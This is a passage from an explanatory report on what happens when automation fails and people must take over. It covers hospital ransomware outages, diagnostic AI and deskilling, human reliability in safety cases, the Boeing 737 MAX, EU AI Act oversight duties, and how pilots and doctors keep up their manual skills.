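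The study measures the performance of the whole fallback, people and paper together, which was considerably worse than normal care. The extra deaths do not measure lost manual skill, because staff lost test results, scans, telephones and drug histories all at once, and doctors who had trained on paper would also have struggled without them.

Two other studies appear to point in opposite directions, but neither is well suited to settling the question. Zhao and colleagues compared whole years with and without an attack, and found no difference in deaths, length of stay or patient volume. A yearly average could hide a short rise in deaths, since a 35% increase lasting three weeks would raise the year's total by only about 2%.

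The WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted English hospitals for about a week in May 2017. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals scored about 7 points higher on a standardised mortality index for that year (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). On such indices, 100 usually means the expected number of deaths. One week could raise a year's deaths by 7% only if nearly five times the normal number of patients died that week. It seems much more likely that the hospitals WannaCry hit already differed from the rest, perhaps because they had older equipment or less money.

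### Effects on other hospitals

When a hospital turns patients away, nearby hospitals become part of the fallback. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) examined this in California. Abouk and Powell identified eight attacks, which disrupted 15 hospitals between 2014 and 2020 (reported in Gotkine, *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*, 2024). Emergency visits fell by up to 16% at the attacked hospitals and rose by 7% at those nearby (reported in Healthcare Brew, *Study when one hospital is hacked others are hurt too*, 2024).

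It is less clear whether this harms patients at the neighbouring hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths among patients admitted there. But a study by Pham and colleagues, cited by Straw and colleagues, looked at people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The second figure may well come from very few patients, since one survivor in 22 would give 4.5%. Both findings could hold if crowding mainly harms patients who need treatment within minutes. Few admitted patients do, so harm to them would barely change the average across all admissions.

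Some hospitals have no other hospital close enough to help. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from an attacked rural hospital than from an attacked urban one. Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and hospitals that serve mainly poor patients, as McDill (2026) announced in July in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*.

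Patients can also suffer when a supplier's systems fail. Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for London hospitals, was hit by a cyberattack in 2024. Straw and colleagues cite reports of one confirmed death and 170 cases of harm from cancelled transfusions and operations. The hospitals' doctors could not safely give blood without the laboratory, even though they still had their own computers and skills.

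### Harm that nobody records

*Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes the best-known individual case, in which an Alabama hospital lost its computers for eight days in 2019. A lawsuit alleged that staff could not see a baby's heartbeat at the nurses' station, missed signs that the umbilical cord was around its neck, and so did not perform a caesarean section in time. The baby suffered brain damage and died nine months later. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether the outage caused the death.

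Hospitals probably miss many less dramatic harms, because staff normally report them through the same computers that have failed, so Straw and colleagues also searched Reddit. They took 132 distinct harms from the published studies and 184 from posts by patients and staff. In the posts, patients and staff described problems that the studies had largely missed, such as nurses handing out whistles and bells after the patients' call buttons stopped working. But nobody can verify an anonymous post, and people with bad experiences have more reason to write one. Hospitals can use the combined list of 316 harms to decide what to prepare for, but not to estimate how common each harm is.

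### What diagnostic AI falls back to

AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses does not deliver treatment, so it is outside the FDA's closed-loop guidance. Its fallback usually gets little attention because it seems obvious that the doctor will read the scan without the software if it stops. The EU's AI Act similarly relies on people to take over. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply to medical devices, manufacturers will have to make sure that the people overseeing the AI can ignore its output or stop it, and hospitals will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act does not specify how well those people must perform once the AI is off.

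Stopping the software is also the easy case, because everybody knows it has stopped. A closed-loop pump can detect a missing sensor, but an image-reading system may keep marking scans after a hospital installs a new scanner whose images it reads badly. Nothing triggers a fallback until a doctor notices the problem. To notice it, the doctor has to look properly at scans on which the AI found nothing, and the earlier mammography experiment suggests that people examine scans less well when they expect the AI's help.

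The fallback can also run short of staff. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Suppose a programme with 1,000 mammograms a day replaces the second radiologist with AI. If the AI stops, radiologists must do 1,000 extra readings a day until it returns, which takes 20 hours a day at 50 readings an hour. The remaining radiologists may still have the skill, but there will be too few of them if the programme has stopped employing the others.

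How much a loss of unaided skill matters depends on how often doctors still work unaided. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find a growth from 28% to 33%, while their unaided rate falls to 24%. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of 10,000 procedures, doctors find growths in 495 more patients with AI and in four fewer without it, so the loss hardly matters. If the hospital has AI in only half of its rooms, the gain is 250 patients and the loss is 200, which cancels most of the benefit.

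Deskilling may therefore do more harm in a hospital that is halfway through introducing AI than in one that uses AI everywhere. This calculation assumes that doctors in the second hospital lose no more skill than the others, although they get almost no practice without AI. If their unaided rate collapsed, even a short outage could do real harm.

Hardly any hospitals could do this calculation with their own figures, because they would need to know how well their doctors perform without the AI. Colonoscopy is unusual because several studies have measured this, though they disagree about whether performance falls. Regular sessions without AI would let hospitals measure this performance and give doctors practice. A hospital that waits several years before starting these sessions will have no earlier figure to compare with, and some of its doctors will never have worked without the software.

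## How do engineers justify relying on a human response?

If a blood-pressure pump holds a fixed dose when its sensor fails, its manufacturer is counting on a nurse to take over. The manufacturer should be able to show that this is reasonable before anyone uses the pump. Manufacturers usually do this in a safety case, which the new UN rules for automated driving also rely on. Engineers can run a hundred valves on a test bench until some of them break, but they need other ways to find out how often a nurse will fail.

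### Claiming a human action

To count a person as a safeguard, an engineer names the hazard, states what the person must do and by when, estimates how often the person will fail, and gives evidence. In a hypothetical entry for the pump, the hazard is that the patient's blood pressure drifts while the dose stays fixed. A nurse must answer the alarm, check the patient and set a new dose within five minutes. The manufacturer expects one failure in 100 alarms, based on a trial with nurses on a simulated ward.

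Nuclear regulators have detailed rules for relying on a human response. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) guides inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. A plant's owner may count on an operator to act only if the operator has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures that staff can be relied on to follow. The owner breaks the task into steps, works out how long they take, and compares the total with the time available. Walking through the task in the real plant gives better evidence than discussing it over drawings, and an important or unfamiliar task may need a trial in a realistic simulator.

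ONR holds that a rarely performed task needs more analysis because it is unfamiliar to operators, whereas owners sometimes argue that its rarity means it needs little. ONR also tells inspectors to look for operators who rely so heavily on automatic protection that they may not act reliably themselves. Both points follow Bainbridge's reasoning closely.

The time limit is often the weakest part of a claim that a human will respond. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites an alarm-design guideline that allows an operator about ten minutes for each high-priority alarm. Johnsen and Park treat two minutes as an exceptional minimum, based on the 2009 case in which pilots landed an airliner on the Hudson River after birds disabled its engines. Drivers get far less time, though Johnsen and Park note that driving is more structured.

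### Controllability in cars

Carmakers use a coarser method. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Together, the three ratings set the level of the safety requirements, from A to D, with D the strictest. The last column of the table shows the level for a fault with the highest severity and exposure.

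| Class | Meaning | Drivers or others able to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Nearly all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Under 90% | D |

A carmaker that can show nine in ten drivers would cope may build the system to the cheaper level C instead of D. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that engineers have to make many assumptions to assign these ratings, even with the examples in the standard's annex.

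*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the assumed driver as average, in suitable condition and with standard training. If automation does most of the driving for ten years, the average driver may get worse, but cars already on the road will still have the hardware that suited the earlier rating.

The same paper expects controllability to rise to C3 for automation at Level 3 and above, because the person may be unable to take control. This choice is cautious, since it hardly relies on the driver to prevent harm. The paper's examples, such as a blind person or someone who never learned to drive, suit Level 4 better than Level 3, because a Level 3 user must be a qualified driver.

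For driverless vehicles, Shinde and colleagues propose rating how reliably the vehicle's own fallback reaches a safe state in time. Engineers would have to report the test conditions, the definition of failure, the number of tests and the lower end of the confidence interval. They would also compare what the fallback is designed to do with what it achieves in tests, because a pull-over function is less useful on a road with a blocked hard shoulder. Carmakers could report human takeovers the same way and include how long it had been since the drivers last drove by hand.

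ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers situations such as a camera that works as designed but cannot detect objects through fog, and many of the handovers that drivers will face fall under it too.

### Estimating how often people fail

Human reliability analysis tries to put a number on a person's chance of failure. Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a method called SPAR-H, which starts from a standard error rate and multiplies it for good or bad conditions. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced where its numbers came from. Some of them are:

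| Condition | Working out what is wrong | Carrying out the action |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Little experience or training | × 10 | × 3 |
| High experience or training | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| No written procedure | × 50 | × 50 |
| Missing or misleading instruments | × 50 | × 50 |

Suppose an operator under high stress has to diagnose a fault and then act. With ordinary training, the operator fails 2% of the time at diagnosis and 0.2% at the action, or about 2.2% in total. With little training, the failure rates are 20% and 0.6%, or about 20.6% in total, and nearly all of the increase comes from diagnosis.

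These numbers are less precise than they look. Many come from a 1983 handbook, in which the matching entry for inexperience is only a factor of two. Boring and Blackman attribute the current values of 10 and 3 to expert judgement. They also warn that the effects of the conditions may not multiply, and that one condition may influence another. SPAR-H has no level for a veteran who is out of practice, so the analyst has to decide whether a captain with 15,000 hours and three landings a month has "high" or "low" experience. That choice changes the diagnosis error rate by a factor of 20.

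The method also suits control rooms better than cars. Its standard failure rate assumes the operator has about 30 minutes to diagnose the problem, and the handbook treats failure as certain if the operator has only one minute. Most drivers manage to take over in seconds, because a blocked lane is much easier to understand than a leak in a reactor's cooling system.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared such estimates, made with several methods, with how real crews performed in a nuclear simulator. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) combines that work, which had 14 crews, with an American study of four crews. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the methods' predictions differed by a factor of about 10 in one group of scenarios and 30 to 100 in another. The methods ranked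 the tasks mostly in the right order, but many underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest ones.

In one of those hard tasks, the crew had to start emergency cooling once the water in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the gauges had stuck slightly above 12% when the generators were actually empty, so a crew that followed the procedure exactly would never start the cooling. The researchers saw some operators follow procedures literally even when this worked against goals they understood well, apparently to save mental effort under stress. An analyst who gives credit for a good written procedure could easily miss this risk.

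With so few crews, the studies could not measure low failure rates either. Even when no crew failed a task, the plausible values for its true failure rate spanned a factor of about 1,000, and the researchers could rule out only rates above roughly one in ten. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of any claim that operators will fail less than once in 100,000 times, even when several human actions are combined.

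### When better automation still lowers the risk

The rate of failed handovers is the rate of handovers multiplied by the chance that each one fails. Take some illustrative figures. If a car needs one handover every 10,000 hours and drivers fail 1% of them, one handover fails every million hours. If lack of practice raises the chance of failure to 5%, one fails every 200,000 hours. For a million cars that each drive themselves for 300 hours a year, that means 1,500 failed handovers a year instead of 300. (Not every failed handover ends in a crash.)

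Better automation can compensate by making handovers rarer. Write *h* for handovers per hour and *p* for the chance that one fails, with 1 for the old system and 2 for the new one. The new system has fewer failed handovers if

*h*₂ × *p*₂ < *h*₁ × *p*₁, which is the same as *p*₂ / *p*₁ < *h*₁ / *h*₂.

Failed handovers become less frequent only if handovers become rarer by a larger factor than the operator's chance of failure grows. If that chance grows fivefold, from 1% to 5%, the automation has to run more than five times as long between handovers, which means more than 50,000 hours instead of 10,000.

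| Handovers | Chance of failure | Failed handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1% | 1 per 1,000,000 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 5% | 1 per 200,000 hours |
| 1 per 50,000 hours | 5% | 1 per 1,000,000 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 5% | 1 per 2,000,000 hours |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 100% | 1 per 1,000,000 hours |

The last row shows that the loss has a limit, because drivers' failure rate cannot exceed 100%. Once handovers are more than 100 times rarer than they were, the new system is safer by this measure even if drivers fail every one. The difficult stage comes before that, when the automation is good enough for people to lose practice but they still have to take over fairly often.

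The formula doesn't account for changes in how hard the handovers are. Engineers usually automate the easy cases first, so the handovers that remain tend to be harder, and *p* can rise even if nobody loses any skill. The formula also omits errors that the automation makes without triggering a handover. The estimates of *p* are poor too; if two methods give failure rates that differ by a factor of ten, that difference is larger than the fivefold effect of lost practice in this example.

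Lower total risk doesn't justify a bad handover. British nuclear operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and ONR warns that owners may justify poor task design with calculations showing that human error hardly matters. If a cheap improvement would bring the chance of human error from 5% back down to 2%, the owner should make it even if the plant already meets its target.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

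The safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on a human response that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Boeing gave the plane larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, so it added software called MCAS that moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds later. It used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

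Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. In justifying the design, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)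 guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the design requirements were.

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator, but it made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The pilots in the test saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to identify the stabiliser problem among all these warnings.

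Their responses varied. On the Lion Air flight before the crash, another crew met the same fault, countered MCAS several times, and then switched off the electric trim. The captain switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight, which landed safely. The crew of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes without switching off the electric trim, but they didn't fully correct its last few inputs. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they later turned the electric trim back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

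The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said neither crew had responded as the company and its regulator expected. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA, including rechecking assumptions about pilots' responses for other airliners, developing proper methods for testing those assumptions, and requiring cockpit systems that help pilots decide which problem to deal with first. The board also noted the resemblance to flight 447, whose crew faced a series of fault messages that did not lead them to the right procedure.

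The FAA had long known about the gap in its methods. In a 2002 study with the industry, it found no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once for each high reading, and pilots had to complete new simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes consider "realistic pilot response times". It also barred approval of new airliner designs after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise. Congress later exempted two further versions of the MAX from that deadline, provided Boeing made other safety improvements. "Realistic" is a better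 standard than "immediate", but the Act left the FAA to decide what counts as realistic.

This case concerns untested assumptions more than faded skill. Nobody measured whether the pilots had lost the ability to fly by hand or trim the aircraft. Before the first crash, pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, so the crew could not have forgotten how it worked. The alerts could have confused a well-practiced pilot just as much. But untested assumptions would also hide a loss of skill, because an engineer who assumes people will respond correctly has no reason to check whether they still can.

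### Better evidence and what it costs

A convincing test would use the people who will have to respond, including those who are out of practice. After the MAX recommendations, HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. A comparable test for a Level 3 car would use drivers who have let the automation do their motorway driving for a year or two, rather than volunteers who still regularly drive manually.

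The test should also come as a surprise, as the BEA recommended for pilot training. Engineers should simulate the original fault with all its consequences. If Boeing had fed its simulator a false angle-of-attack reading, the other alerts would also have appeared.

The manufacturer or operator should then repeat the test after people have used the system for several years. ONR considers it good practice to keep, throughout a plant's life, a list of every human action the safety case relies on, and suggests the list may include any refresher training.

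Testing human responses takes many participants. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of people fail requires 59 participants and no failures. Showing that fewer than 1% fail requires 299, again with no failures. Each new version of the system may also need new participants, because a person can be properly surprised only once or so. According to a note in ISO 26262, 20 drivers who all pass are adequate evidence for class C2, but a test for C1 may not be feasible. However, 20 passes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Such a test would also be poor at detecting lost skill. If lost skill raised the true failure rate from 1% to 5%, all 20 drivers would still pass 36% of the time, compared with 82% before.

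People in a simulator know that they cannot die and that something is likely to go wrong. A good result may therefore overstate how well they would respond to a problem after six quiet hours over an ocean.

These objections are strong against using tests to prove a very low failure rate, but much weaker against testing at all, because a small test can expose a bad assumption. If half of all crews would mishandle a fault, a test with five crews has a 97% chance of including at least one that does. Researchers can also learn more from each person by recording how close they came to failing. In the nuclear simulator studies, the difficulties crews ran into helped researchers distinguish between tasks with identical failure counts.

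Some of this evidence would be easy to collect. Airline pilots already train regularly in simulators, so an instructor could add one unannounced failure to a session. Level 3 cars already record every transition demand, and these records come from real users who were not expecting a test. They still need careful interpretation, because ONR warns that failures in operating experience may go unreported.

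### The EU AI Act

The oversight duties that the EU's AI Act sets for medical AI apply to every system it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and ignore or stop it. Stopping the system must leave it in a safe state. Organisations that use the system must ensure that overseers are competent and trained, and give them authority and support.

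The duty to provide technical backup is weaker. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but are not required to.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as AI safety components in electricity supply. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Cars and civil aircraft are mostly outside these duties, although the EU has to take the duties into account when it writes future vehicle and aviation rules.

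Johnsen and Park prefer "meaningful human control" to oversight. They argue that an overseer can prevent an accident only if the whole system, including the staffing, the alarms and the time available, suits human limits. Their criticism seems fair for emergencies. A stop button is clearly needed, but the person beside it may have ten seconds to decide and may not have run the process by hand for years. The Act's general duties on risk management and testing give regulators some room to ask for evidence that such a person would succeed. Technical standards under the Act could ask for that evidence explicitly, with a time limit for each response and a date for the next test.

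## How can manual skill be kept up while automation does the work?

Airline pilots can practise flying by hand on ordinary flights by switching off the autopilot. Airlines and regulators have argued for years about how often pilots should do this, so aviation has the longest record of trying to preserve a skill that people rarely use because of automation. Medicine is now considering similar ideas for doctors who work with AI.

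### What regulators ask of airlines

The main US guidance is the FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022). It says that pilots must be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, even for a whole flight, and that airlines should encourage them to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals at least periodically, with different amounts of automation. A pilot might switch off only the autopilot on one flight, and the flight director and automatic throttle as well on another. The captain decides each time, based on the weather, terrain, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience.

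The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number, and no one has good enough data on how fast manual skill fades to justify one.

Simulator sessions should include surprises, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that passing them may not show how skilled they are. One suggested exercise is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. Airlines should use training results, pilot surveys and flight data to check whether their policy works.

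EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin revised that June. EASA notes that the FAA circular allows for extensive hand-flying in normal operations, and wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practise with passengers on board. It also asks airlines to monitor how often and how far pilots stray from the usual precision, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

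Both documents are advice, and the binding rules require less. US airlines must train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, including stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed, the two problems the crew of flight 447 faced. A US airline pilot must also have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). The long-haul captains who flew imprecisely in the German simulator experiment had made more landings than that on average. Leonidov (2025) adds in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that no rule specifically requires regular hand-flying practice between annual checks.

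Gan and Gan describe stricter rules for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties. They must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, because they learn little about handling faults during a quiet shift.

### Why pilots avoid practice

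Most pilots want to practise manual flying. The *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), by the airlines' trade association IATA, surveyed 5,650 respondents. About four in five of those who answered the question said that manual practice was not becoming less important, but only 36% said their airline allowed hand-flying without limitations. The share was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa.

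More than half of the pilots who answered said they never flew an approach with the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director all off. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots reported recent hand-flying at cruising altitude, where flight 447 stalled. This is partly because airspace rules require the autopilot at those heights, where aircraft fly close together vertically. Pilots therefore need a simulator to practise this, but respondents said simulator sessions seldom cover it.

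Some pilots hesitate to fly by hand even when their airline allows it. In the survey, 37% had at some point been reluctant to disengage the autopilot. Their reasons included fatigue, bad weather, busy airspace, lack of confidence and fear of punishment. Airlines record flight data and flag unusual deviations, which are more likely when a pilot flies by hand. Some respondents described warning letters, or airlines whose manuals encouraged hand-flying while managers penalised pilots for the results. More pilots ranked airline policy as the main cause of fading skill (1,129) than any other factor.

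The survey is better evidence of what pilots' reasons are than of how common each reason is, because pilots chose whether to take part, about a third had dropped out by the later questions, and only 4% were based in North America.

Training managers reported the same fear of flight-data alerts in a survey of 23 airlines by the consultant Sunjoo Advani, described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Some also said that less experienced pilots practised least. Advani thinks simulators teach basic skills well but are too forgiving and cannot reproduce real fatigue, traffic and surprise. The airlines disagreed about whether to make practice on real flights compulsory.

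RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a group of aviation authorities and companies in the Americas, recommends that airlines tolerate larger deviations by crews who are practising manual flying until they improve. This is probably the most useful of the recommendations, since it costs little and removes a reason pilots give for avoiding practice. Airlines would still have to act on dangerous flying, so they would need to tell pilots in advance which deviations they will overlook.

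Short practice sessions may be enough to keep up manual skill. RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis in which pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. However, a sudden handover may leave no time to warm up.

How often pilots need these sessions is much less certain. Leonidov assumes that skill decays exponentially, falling by 30% in four months, and that pilots should stay above 80% of their original level. Under those assumptions, a pilot would need to practise about every two and a half months. But Leonidov attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot on only one occasion and so could not measure a rate of decay.

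### Proposals for medicine

Doctors cannot directly copy how pilots maintain their skills, because many doctors have no realistic simulator and their ordinary work involves real patients. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists several proposals from the medical literature. Hospitals could schedule some work without AI, ask doctors to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer, or require trainees to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they can use AI. They could also test how well doctors perform without AI.

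There is no trial evidence on whether scheduled work without AI preserves skill. The Polish colonoscopy study is hard to use in support of the idea, because the doctors there already worked without AI on some days. Either they lost skill despite this part-time practice, or they did not lose skill and the study gives no reason to think they needed more practice.

There is a clearer reason to ask doctors, particularly trainees, to think before they consult the AI. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that trainees who always start from the AI's list of possible diagnoses never practise making their own. A radiologist could similarly read a scan and record a conclusion before the software shows its marks.

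Thinking first, before seeing the AI's opinion, seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, clinicians who used it as a second opinion, and clinicians with only conventional resources. The first group scored 9.9 percentage points higher than the clinicians without AI, and the second group scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. But the trial measured diagnostic accuracy with the AI's help, and did not test whether thinking first preserved clinicians' ability to work without it. In everyday use, a hurried doctor might enter a token guess just to see the AI's answer.

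Some researchers want to delay trainees' access to AI. Developments Today's *Why the warning is gaining urgency* reports on a *Nature Medicine* article that proposes trainees first learn to reason unaided, then learn when to trust AI, and then use it under supervision. Anthropic's trial with programmers supports the concern behind this proposal, but the comparison of six endoscopists does not, and neither study tested the full sequence.

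Regular unaided tests would at least show whether there is a problem. Gan and Gan propose testing on new cases with known answers and counting false alarms as well as misses, because a doctor who called every scan abnormal would miss nothing. By their calculation, 100 abnormal and 100 normal cases would be enough to identify a group that falls far short of a required standard, but too few to detect a small recent decline. Running the AI alone on the same cases would also show whether it had become less accurate unnoticed.

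### Skill as a stock

How much unaided work is enough? Several papers from 2026 approach this by treating skill as a stock, like water in a leaking tank. Practice adds to it and disuse drains it. Singh and colleagues use the following symbols:

- *h* is the share of the work that goes through the person instead of being left to the AI.
- π is the probability that the AI fails.
- *s* is the person's skill, and α is the AI's performance when it works.
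- γ is how fast skill erodes, and φ is how fast the person learns.

The model covers people who perform less well than the AI, so α − *s* is the gap between them. In each period, such a person's skill changes in two ways:

loss = γ(1 − *h*)(1 − π)(α − *s*)

gain = φ*h*π(1 − π)(α − *s*)

The loss comes from work the person leaves to a functioning AI, and the gain from work in which the person takes part. The gain includes both π and 1 − π because Singh and colleagues assume that people learn partly from seeing good AI output and partly from having to manage when the AI fails. People would have no good output to learn from if the AI always failed, and no practice at managing without it if it never did.

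Skill stays constant when the loss equals the gain. Both contain (1 − π)(α − *s*), which cancels out and leaves

γ(1 − *h*) = φ*h*π

γ = *h*(φπ + γ)

*h* = γ/(φπ + γ).

This is the minimum share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill. If they learn as fast as they forget, γ = φ and the formula becomes *h* = 1/(1 + π). With an AI that fails 10% of the time, people must work on 91% of cases. With one that fails 1% of the time, the share rises to 99%, so the AI could handle only one case in 100 alone, too few for most organisations to justify buying it.

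Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses the same formula and calls this result the reliability paradox. He estimates 92% for radiology, assuming the AI fails 10% of the time, and 75% for software development, assuming it fails 30% of the time. He chose the inputs to fit published evidence, but nobody has directly measured γ or φ in either profession, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If people learned ten times as fast as they forgot, the share would be 50% for an AI that fails 10% of the time and 91% for one that fails 1% of the time.

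"Working on a case" is also imprecise, because Singh and colleagues count careful review as well as doing the task by hand. Their model assumes that anyone at least as good as the AI keeps that skill without practice, which is hard to believe of a pilot or a surgeon.

### Do people learn only when the AI fails?

The high percentages depend on the assumption that learning requires AI failures. Bauer states it outright, describing failures as "the only learning events". Singh and colleagues also consider other possibilities, by replacing π(1 − π) in the gain with a general term ℓ(π). The minimum share is then

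*h* = γ(1 − π)/[φℓ(π) + γ(1 − π)].

The table shows what this gives for several versions of ℓ(π), again with γ = φ.

| What people learn from | ℓ(π) | AI fails 10% of the time | AI fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI output combined with practice during failures | π(1 − π) | 91% | 99% |
| Practice during failures only | π | 90% | 99% |
| Any case they work on, with extra learning from failures | 0.5 + π(1 − π) | 60% | 66% |
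| Working alongside a functioning AI | 1 − π | 50% | 50% |

(The 0.5 in the third row is an arbitrary choice.)

The paradox is weak in the third row and disappears in the fourth. If people also learned ten times as fast as they forgot, the share in the fourth row would be only 9%.

Evidence from pilots suggests that people can keep up a manual skill by practising while the automation is working. Pilots practise hand-flying on flights where the autopilot works well, and those who have flown more in recent weeks fly more accurately. A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can also learn from every case, including those the AI gets right. ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026) summarises an article in which ACCME's chief executive, Graham McMahon, argues that AI advice about a particular patient can build learning into everyday care. McMahon also warns that fluent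 answers can give doctors an illusion of understanding.

The assumption is more realistic for people who only approve the AI's work. A programmer who accepts correct code without thinking it through learns little from it, and learns from faulty code only after noticing the fault. What people do with each case may therefore matter more than the number of cases. The formula shows what the answer depends on, but hospitals shouldn't use it to set rotas until someone has measured learning and forgetting in a real job.

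### When better automation leaves a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model what an organisation would choose to do if it understood all this. In the model, people and an automated checker both look for errors. When the checker is very good, human skill adds less but still takes time and money to maintain, so the organisation invests less in it.

In one simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker keeps all its routine practice. It detects 86.8% of errors when the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% when it works, but keeps no routine practice and detects only 21.5% when it first fails. The second organisation still misses fewer errors in the long run (8.8% against 15.0%) because failures are uncommon. Dropping routine practice is therefore reasonable on average, but very bad for anyone who depends on the organisation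 when the checker first fails.

Promising to retrain people after a failure does not solve this, because training takes time. Suppose a task requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. They must then start at a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to still be able to do the task until the training takes effect.

A regulator could instead set a minimum rate of unaided detection. In the simulation, requiring the organisation with the excellent checker to detect at least half of all errors during a failure raises its costs by about 15%. A cheaper emergency measure is to accept more false alarms. If that organisation accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, its initial detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill. In a hospital, this would mean calling back more healthy patients for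 a second look.

### What practice costs

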